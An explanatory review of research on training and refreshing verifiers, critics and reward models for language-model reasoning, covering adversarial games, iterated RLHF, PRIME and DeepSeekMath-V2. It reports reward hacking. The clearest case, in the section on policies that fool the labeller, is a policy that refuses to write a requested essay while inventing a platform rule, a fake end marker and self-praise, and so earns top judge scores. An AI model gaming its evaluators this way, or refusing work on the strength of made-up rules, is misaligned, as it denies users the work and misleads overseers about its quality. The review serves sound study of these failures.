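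Suppose a solution to 3p + 5 = 26 contains the step "3p = 21", and the generator changes it to "3p = 24". The model reaches p = 7 in seven of eight attempts (88%) when it continues from the original step. It answers 8 every time when it continues from the rewritten step, so its success rate falls to 0%. The error therefore counts as valid, and the critic then judges the rewritten step.

| Outcome | Critic's reward | Generator's reward |
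|---|---|---|
| Valid error, critic calls it incorrect | +1 | −1 |
| Valid error, critic calls it correct | −1 | +1 |
| Rewritten step fails the validity test | none | −1 |

If the model had corrected the slip in just one of the eight attempts, the test would have discarded the step even though it was wrong. The test discards many real errors this way, but rarely labels a correct step as wrong. If a rewritten step were harmless and left the success rate at 75%, all eight attempts would fail in only about one in 65,000 tests.

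The test also can't validate an error that still leads to the right answer. In an example from Juneja and colleagues, a solution cancels a factor of x − 1 and then sets x = 1. The cancellation amounts to dividing by zero, but the solution still reaches the expected answer. Their own verifier caught this error, while one trained on labels from a search method missed it. But a verifier trained against an adversary learns only from the errors that adversary can write. Theirs still accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, and they suspect their generator struggled to produce such mistakes.

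### Accuracy after each stage

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps from three human-labelled benchmarks, so random guessing would score 50%. DeltaBench is the hardest of the three because its steps come from models that write long chains of reasoning, unlike those in the critic's training data.

| Critic | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench | PRM800K errors caught | DeltaBench errors caught |
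|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.8% | 52.8% | 48.2% | 81.6% | 74.7% |
| After human labels | 70.8% | 71.0% | 54.9% | 74.2% | 64.0% |
| After round 1 of the game | 76.8% | 72.8% | 58.8% | 86.1% | 49.3% |
| After round 2 | 77.7% | 75.8% | 60.5% | 76.9% | 52.8% |

The game improved the critic's accuracy on all three benchmarks. A process reward model trained on the same human labels, but built on a model specialised in mathematics, scored 69.7%, 73.6% and 58.5%. The final critic beat that model on all three benchmarks, whereas the critic trained only on human labels beat it just on ProcessBench.

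The adversary may not account for all of the improvement, because the training method changed along with the data. In the first stage, the critic imitated good critiques. In the game, it learned by reinforcement from its own right and wrong critiques. Chen and colleagues did not run the same reinforcement learning on PRM800K steps, which would have separated the two effects. The method clearly matters, because the critic did worse when they changed how it was trained in round 1. They had paired right and wrong critiques of the same step, and without this pairing the critic scored 75.0% on ProcessBench instead of 76.8%. That difference is twice the gain from round 2.

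The last two columns are less encouraging for using the critic as a reward. On DeltaBench, the final critic accepted 47% of wrong steps, up from 36% before the game. Its overall accuracy rose because it accepted 68% of correct steps instead of 46%. If the critic's errors were random, the change would still help a policy, since J, the factor that scales the learning signal, would rise from 0.10 to 0.21. But if a policy can learn to produce the wrong steps that the critic accepts, it may have more of them to exploit with the final critic.

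The style shortcut that may have spoiled some prover-verifier games could also explain this decline. Here the generator writes all the wrong steps and ordinary solvers write all the correct ones, so a critic that relied on style would miss other models' errors. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to weaken this shortcut by adding a policy's solutions to the good examples when their answers match an expert's, and corrupted expert solutions to the bad ones. Chen and colleagues did not test for the shortcut, but the rise in errors caught on PRM800K suggests that the critic did not rely on style alone.

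The critic also helped other models search for solutions. The models wrote one step at a time and retried any step the critic rejected, up to five times. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 47.0% to 54.5% and Qwen2.5-32B's from 78.0% to 83.0%. A majority vote over five guided searches raised these to 62.8% and 85.2%, compared with 55.6% and 82.0% for voting without the critic.

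Results on the 2024 AIME were less consistent. Qwen2.5-32B with voting improved from 16.7% to 23.3%, or two more problems out of 30. A stronger reasoning model searching without voting fell from 53.8% to 52.6%. The team didn't report any searches guided by the critic trained only on human labels, so we can't tell from these results how much the adversarial rounds contributed.

### Why the newest opponent taught less

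For round 2, Chen and colleagues first paired the round-1 generator with the round-1 critic, as a level 3 method would. The generator fooled that critic with only 13.2% of its valid errors. When they added data from this pairing to the round-1 data, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They then paired the same generator with the original critic, and it fooled that critic 32.5% of the time. Training the original critic on data from this second pairing and the round-1 games gave the final score of 77.7%.

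They compare this to chess, where people improve most against opponents of similar skill, and suspect that the lopsided game led to overfitting. A rough calculation supports the idea. The critic judges each error four times, and a training pair needs at least one right and one wrong verdict. If the critic misjudges an error with probability p each time, independently, the chance of getting both is

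1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴,

or 78% when p is 32.5% and 43% when p is 13.2%. Real mistakes cluster on particular steps, so both figures are too high, but the lopsided game still has fewer errors to learn from, and they may be unusual ones.

The results may also differ because of which critic wrote the critiques. In the successful version, the critic trained on its own critiques. In the failed version, the new critiques came from the round-1 critic, and Chen and colleagues don't specify which critic they retrained. They also compared the two pairings on ProcessBench, one of the benchmarks in their final results, so the 0.9-point gain over round 1 may be partly luck.

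All of the final critic's adversarial data came from games against the original critic, not its immediate predecessor, which makes the data closer to level 1 than level 3. This doesn't mean that up-to-date opponents are generally worse. In the main run of the 2024 prover-verifier game, Kirchner and colleagues kept training each sneaky prover until it could fool the current verifier. Chen and colleagues gave their generator 6,000 training examples per round, regardless of how often it won. Training the generator more against the round-1 critic might have restored the balance, but they did not try this.

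An experiment with the roles reversed gives mixed support for the idea of balance. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a solver to keep its correct answers when a misleading critic attacked them and to fix its wrong ones when a helpful critic pointed out a mistake. In the second round, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 49.0% to 51.7%, which Wang and colleagues credit to stronger attacks, but the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's fell from 57.6% to 56.1%. The attacks may have become too strong for the smaller model, although its critics were also smaller models.

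A critic can also win too easily by relying on shortcuts. In *TraceForge* (2026), a critic learns to distinguish real reasoning from a model's imitations of it. A critic smaller than the generator picked up shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It scored well on held-out pairs but gave the generator nothing to learn from, so the developers switched to a critic at least as large as the generator. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) likewise recommends a critic at least as capable as the policy.

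### The generator needs two rewards

The generator can easily fool the critic by leaving the step correct. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the generator on equal numbers of three kinds of attempt: rewrites that failed the validity test, valid errors that the critic caught, and valid errors that fooled the critic. Only the last kind earned a positive reward.

With this training, the share of rewrites that passed the validity test rose from 21.5% to 33.6% over two rounds. Among valid errors, the share that fooled the original critic rose from 20.6% to 30.3%. Multiplying the two shares shows that about 10% of the final generator's attempts were valid errors that fooled the original critic, up from about 4%.

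When the team left out the failed rewrites, only 12.1% of the round-1 generator's attempts were valid, a smaller share than before it played the game. The valid ones fooled the original critic 19.6% of the time, compared with 32.5% under the full reward. The generator therefore needed feedback on both whether a step was wrong and whether it was convincing.

### Policies trained with later critics

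Chen and colleagues never trained a policy against their critic. Guided search puts some pressure on the critic, since the solver can retry a step until it passes, but it stops after five retries and never changes the solver's weights. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, warns that agreement rates measured without such a search overstate a verifier's value for training. It recommends scoring a trained policy's attempts with both the verifier used in training and a panel of verifiers the policy never saw. A policy that has really improved should score well with both.

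Several later projects trained policies with critics that had learned from an adversary or alongside the policy. Juneja and colleagues used their finished verifier to train Gemma-3-12B, which reached 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 83.0% with a process reward model trained on non-adversarial data and 80.0% with a reward for final answers alone. Their policy also earned reward for correct final answers, which makes it less likely to exploit the verifier. They summed the verifier's scores over all steps, so a policy could earn more by writing more steps. They report final accuracies but not how the verifier's scores or the solutions' lengths changed during training.

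*RL Tango* (2025) describes a verifier that trains alongside the policy. In a small test on joining the last letters of words, a policy trained with a frozen verifier was less accurate than one trained on final answers alone, while a policy trained with a co-trained verifier was more accurate. The frozen verifier gave inaccurate feedback from the start, so this test mostly compares a poor verifier with one that improved. In the main mathematics runs, the developers also reduced the weight on the verifier's step scores to 0.001 by the end, partly to prevent exploitation. This makes the method safer but leaves the verifier's own resistance to exploitation largely untested.

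*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison between a fixed and a co-trained critic. The study split a 7-billion-parameter policy's reasoning into short slices and rewarded the policy for both a correct final answer and the share of slices that a critic judged sound. The co-trained critic learned to distinguish the policy's slices from reference slices and to give verdicts that matched whether the final answer was correct.

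| Policy's reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| Final answer and an ordinary frozen critic | 56.7% | 40.4% |
| Final answer and a frozen critic trained on labelled slices | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| Final answer and a co-trained critic | 61.3% | 44.3% |

Co-training the critic scored 2.7 and 2.3 points higher than training it and then freezing it. This is good evidence that an up-to-date critic gives more useful feedback. The results are weaker evidence about exploitation, because none of the policies collapsed and the answer key provided half of the maximum reward in every run with a critic. The co-trained critic had only 1.5 billion parameters, so a critic smaller than the policy can work, at least when an answer key also provides part of the reward.

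Liu and colleagues also trained the policy without the final-answer reward. It wrote only three slices of reasoning and was rewarded solely on the critic's verdicts. This raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 54.0% to 57.7% in six hours, compared with 16 hours for ordinary training. The experiment comes closest to the missing test, but they did not repeat it with a frozen critic or report whether the critic's scores kept rising after accuracy stopped improving.

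*RLAC* (2025) limits the critic's ability to approve bad work. Its critic identifies one likely fault, such as a false claim in a biography or an input that would break a program, and an external checker decides whether the fault is real. A policy can't earn reward by getting the checker to treat a known fault as harmless, but it can still benefit from faults the critic doesn't identify. The study found co-trained critics more effective than fixed ones, but its reliance on an external checker makes it poor evidence about verifiers that work without one.

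Chen and colleagues have released both the critic trained on human labels and the final one, so other researchers could run the missing test on Self-Play Critic. They could train the same policy against each frozen critic, without rewarding correct answers, and track true accuracy alongside the critic's scores. A third critic, trained with the same reinforcement learning but only on PRM800K steps, would show whether any difference came from the adversary's errors.

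## Refreshing the verifier with the policy's own mistakes

A dedicated adversary is an extra model to train, and it may find flaws that an ordinary policy would never produce. A developer can instead collect answers from the current policy, label them and retrain the verifier on them, which is level 2 adaptation. Iterative goodharting, the version of the 2024 game with a single score-maximising policy, worked this way. This focuses training on flaws the policy can produce, but it usually catches an exploit only after the policy has begun to use it, and it needs a reliable source of labels.

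### Four rounds of retraining

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then trains a policy against that reward model. Iterated RLHF repeats both steps with comparisons of the newest policy's answers. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi used Gao and colleagues' gold-model design to measure how this repetition affects overoptimisation. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their policy 410 million and their main proxy 70 million.

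In each of four rounds, the previous round's policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. The team trained a new proxy from the same initial weights, then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

In the first round, once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200 nats, the gold score collapsed and ended below zero. In the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at high KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. Gains levelled off after the third round for most methods, and every design still showed a little overoptimisation after the fourth.

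The averages overstate how closely the proxy and gold scores agreed. Wolf and colleagues also put both sets of scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions. In every round, these moved apart again at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round. Retraining therefore seems to keep a proxy reliable up to a higher KL divergence, but not indefinitely.

The team tried three ways of choosing the proxy's training data: all comparisons so far, only the newest ones, or an equal sample from each round with the total held constant. Using all comparisons gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round this proxy had four times as much data as the others, and more data reduces overoptimisation even without adaptation. Training a proxy on 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy would have shown how much of the advantage came from the amount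 of data, but the team did not do this.

The proxy trained only on the newest comparisons is better evidence about adaptation, because it learned from as many comparisons as the first-round proxy and the main difference was which policy had written the answers. It still prevented the collapse. This is close to a direct comparison of fixed and refreshed pools of the same size, and the refreshed pool did better. However, the first-round proxy may have been unusually easy to exploit, since Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than guessing when trained on 1,000 comparisons.

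The results also depended on the policy's starting point in each round. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. When the policy instead continued from the previous round, it overoptimised again in round 2, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds 3 and 4. Its answers had lost variety, which left training little to select from, and even a better verifier can't easily correct a policy in that state. Starting from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement but did not fix the most overoptimised runs.

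These results only partly fit the extrapolation by Gao and colleagues, who predicted that repeated retraining would give a benefit proportional to log k for k reward models. The second, third and fourth models would then add 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 units, which roughly matches the levelling off here. But they assumed that the policy continues from where it stopped, which was the worst option here. They also assumed that developers divide a given distance into shorter stages, whereas these policies trained well past their peaks in every round. Stopping each round earlier might have made continuing much safer.

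Repeated retraining may also never produce a stable reward model, meaning one that stays the same when retrained on the answers of the policy optimised against it. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees fast convergence to a stable model, but one of its conditions is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning often violates this condition. In the earlier example, correcting the score of one rare flaw changed most of the policy's answers. Even a stable reward model could be wrong about answers that its policy never gives.

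### Updating a process reward model at every step

A policy has plenty of time to exploit a verifier that stays frozen for 6,000 steps. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, update their verifier at every training step. This is usually difficult because step labels require either human annotators or about ten times as many sampled solutions. Their method, PRIME, requires only labels showing whether each final answer is correct.

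The verifier in PRIME is a language model π_φ, which the method compares with a reference model π_ref. The score for token t of a solution y is

r(y_t) = β log [π_φ(y_t | earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_t | earlier tokens)],

with β set to 0.05. A token that π_φ considers twice as likely as π_ref does therefore scores 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. The token scores add up to β log [π_φ(y)/π_ref(y)] for the whole solution. Training adjusts π_φ so that this total predicts whether the final answer is correct, and the way the total divides among the tokens provides the finer-grained feedback.

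At each step, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and the system grades them with an answer key or a set of tests. It drops problems that are too easy or too hard and updates the verifier on the remaining solutions. It then updates the policy using token scores combined with outcome rewards. Training the policy already requires the outcome labels, so refreshing the verifier needs no further labelling.

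To test whether the updates mattered, Cui and colleagues first trained a verifier on 500,000 additional solutions from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They froze it in one run and kept updating it in another. During both runs, they paired correct solutions with wrong ones and measured how accurately the verifier told them apart. The frozen verifier's accuracy started high and gradually fell, while the updated verifier's accuracy rose. The updated verifier also produced a better policy, although they show this difference only as training curves. An improving policy may make mistakes that are harder to spot, but that alone would not explain why accuracy rose with updates.

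A third run did best. Its verifier began as a copy of the policy's starting model with no training as a verifier, so at first it scored every token zero. It then learned only from the current policy's solutions. In this experiment, pretraining the verifier on half a million solutions from other models made the results worse. Cui and colleagues suspect that starting the verifier and the policy from the same model reduces the mismatch between them.

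In PRIME's headline result, the policy averaged 41.0% across seven mathematics and programming benchmarks after 240 steps, compared with 36.9% for a policy rewarded only for outcomes. Without updates, the blank verifier would have given every token zero, so this comparison shows the value of having a trained verifier, but not how a refreshed verifier compares with a good frozen one.

Beyond some point, a fresher verifier also seems not to help the policy. By default, the system scores each batch of solutions before the verifier has learned from it. When the updated verifier scored the batch again, it was more accurate, but the policy's outcome rewards stayed about the same.

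All of these runs also rewarded correct final answers, so the experiments don't show whether a refreshed verifier could stay reliable as the only source of reward. The frozen verifier may also have declined faster than other kinds would. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that verifiers of this type can generalise worse to unfamiliar solutions than those with a separate scoring output, possibly because they rely more on superficial features of the tokens.

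### A full-scale system for mathematical proofs

PRIME can't judge a proof, because a proof may have no final answer to check and a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning. The developers of *DeepSeekMath-V2* therefore needed another source of labels. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a language model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound one with minor errors or missing details 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier that lists a proof's faults and gives a score s′, with the reward

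1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the mathematicians' score.

A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults it reports. So the mathematicians also scored the verifier's critiques, and the team trained a second verifier, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. The team multiplied the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score justified by an invented fault could earn nothing.

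The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. But these ratings came from the same meta-verifier the team had just used as a reward, so some of the increase could reflect critiques that earn higher ratings without being more accurate.

The proof generator writes a proof and then an assessment of it. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the assessment. If the verifier gives a proof 0, the generator can still earn 0.24 by describing the faults accurately, but earns nothing if it calls the proof correct. This encourages the generator to report faults the verifier detects, but not faults the verifier misses, because the generator can earn the full reward by calling such a proof correct.

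As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so labelling new proofs takes more work. The team automated this in stages:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, independently.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes several assessments, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score given to the proof, that score becomes its label.
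4. If no reported fault survives the checks, the proof gets a label of 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to mathematicians.

Analyzing a proof repeatedly can produce a better label than a single verdict. If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, 32 independent analyses have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. But if each analysis also has a 5% chance of inventing a flaw, there is an 81% chance that at least one of the 32 will do so, which is why the meta-verifier has to confirm any reported flaw. If the verifier has no chance of noticing a flaw, repeating the analysis will never find it, and the flawed proof will enter the new training data as correct.

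In the last two training iterations, this process replaced human labelling entirely. The team reports that the process's labels agreed well with those of experts in quality checks. Each iteration trains the verifier first, then uses its weights to initialise the generator. From the second iteration on, the new verifier starts from a model that can both verify and generate solutions. Weights carry over, unlike in the 2024 prover-verifier game.

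The final system did very well in competitions, although the results depend on different graders:

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, an undergraduate competition | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 | Experts |
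| 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league | Better than GPT-5-Thinking-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | The system's own verifier |
| 2024 Olympiad shortlist | Scores rose as the model revised its proofs up to seven times | The system's own verifier |

The last two results are weaker evidence of proof quality, because the generator learned to earn high scores from a verifier of this kind. The competition results are more convincing. In the competitions, the system started with 64 proofs per problem and revised them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. This gave flawed proofs many chances to pass the verifier, but the experts still accepted most of the resulting proofs. On problems the system did not fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own work.

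None of these results isolates the effect of renewing the verifier. To isolate it, the team would need to train a second generator for just as long against the first verifier and have experts grade both. The increase from 0.85 to 0.96 concerns the meta-verifier's feedback, so it doesn't measure this effect either. The system shows that a renewed verifier can support very strong results, but a frozen one might have supported some of them too.

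Sometimes a verifier needs only a small repair. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of smartphone tasks. Its verifier compares an agent's actions with a reference solution, using exact rules for details such as contact IDs and a language model for free text. An agent exploited the verifier during training, and one added check stopped it. The verifier now includes such checks and agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 recorded attempts, compared with 72% for a language model alone. Adding a check takes much less work than retraining, but somebody has to notice and understand the exploit first.

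### Policies that fool the labeller

Refreshing a verifier helps only if the new labels are better than the verifier's own judgements. This is true in the iterated RLHF experiment, where the gold model is right by definition, and in PRIME, which has an answer key. In other settings, a policy may learn to write answers that fool the labeller as well. Retraining would then teach the verifier to score those answers higher.

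In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as a gold judge to score answers to general requests from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these scores, then froze the judges and trained policies against them. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, the policies overoptimised at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. When 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges reasoned before scoring, the training judge's score and the gold judge's score rose together, which by the usual measure means that the policies had improved and the judges had remained reliable.

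The team inspected 100 answers from one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that all of them used the same trick. For example, when asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused and said that platform rules forbade writing text. It added a fake end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule that banned this very request. The gold judge gave the answer 9 out of 9 and wrote in its reasoning that it saw no adversarial content. Several rewrites of the gold judge's instructions failed to stop the trick from working.

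The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged the policy's answers on the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, a score that placed the policy above Gemini 2.5. The policy scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder requests, but a similar policy trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers scored 86%. Policies built on two other models didn't score as high on the benchmark.

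The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges on the scores alone. At 4 billion parameters, the two versions agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on a fixed test, at 85.9 and 85.1 out of 100. But policies trained against the scores-only judge fooled only that judge, and their gold scores fell. The judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning may have also learned its weaknesses, so that exploits found on the small judge worked on the large one too. This could help explain why Raychev and colleagues, whose gold judge answered without reasoning first, got the opposite ranking. In both studies, the judges most like the gold judge produced the policies it scored highest.

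Liu and colleagues did not refresh their judges, but doing so with the gold judge's labels would have added the refusals to the training data with top marks. The usual sign of overoptimisation, a growing gap between proxy and gold scores, would not have appeared. Using disagreement between two models as the label, as Adv-RM does, would also have failed because the two judges agreed. The team recommends updating judges during training and using several judges or prompts, but this helps only if at least one source of labels gives such refusals low scores.

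Labels from the policy itself are riskier still. One common method treats the most frequent answer in a group of samples as correct. Gupta and Joshi report a run in which the accuracy of such rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. They also describe a reward based on the policy's confidence in its own answers. A policy exploited a frozen version of this reward near step 100, while a version that changed with the policy lasted all 150 steps of the experiment. But in other researchers' longer runs, this kind of reward collapsed. Updating the verifier without independent labels may only delay the problem.

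### How far a few trusted labels can go

Refreshing doesn't require a trusted label for every answer, because an exploit that has spread is easy to find in a small sample. If 30% of the answers that a verifier accepts contain the exploit, a random sample of 20 has a 99.9% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% contain it, the chance is 18%, but the exploit is then doing much less harm. A person taking a quick look at the refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b would have seen that the policy hadn't written the essay. For a check like this, having a labeller with different weaknesses from the verifier matters more than having many labels.

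Several experiments support this reply. Moya and colleagues kept the policy mostly correct in their digit task by checking only a quarter of the accepted answers. Gupta and Joshi report that labels for a targeted 20% of problems prevented collapse in training on majority votes, while labels for a random 20% did not.

The trusted source can also be imperfect. In another experiment in the survey, a system translated the policy's majority answer into the formal language Lean and accepted it only if it could find a proof. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct. Errors could get through because a valid proof may be of a badly translated statement. For one model, training with this check still gave an average of 35.40% across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% from training on true answers. A weaker check, with a precision of 25% to 39%, improved on plain majority voting when researchers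 used it to weight the votes, but did harm when they used it to discard answers.

The number of trusted labels needed depends on the exploit. True answers for a tenth of the problems were enough for Cheng and colleagues but not for Gadetsky and colleagues. Egashira and colleagues alternated their deliberately flawed arithmetic checker with an exact one. According to Gupta and Joshi, using the exact checker on every tenth step turned a permanent plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using the exact checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the text that triggered the flaw.

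That experiment probably understates what trusted labels can do for a refreshed verifier. The exact checker corrected the reward only on the steps that used it, and the flawed checker returned unchanged on the next step. Retraining a learned verifier on the same verdicts could have let each correction affect every later step.
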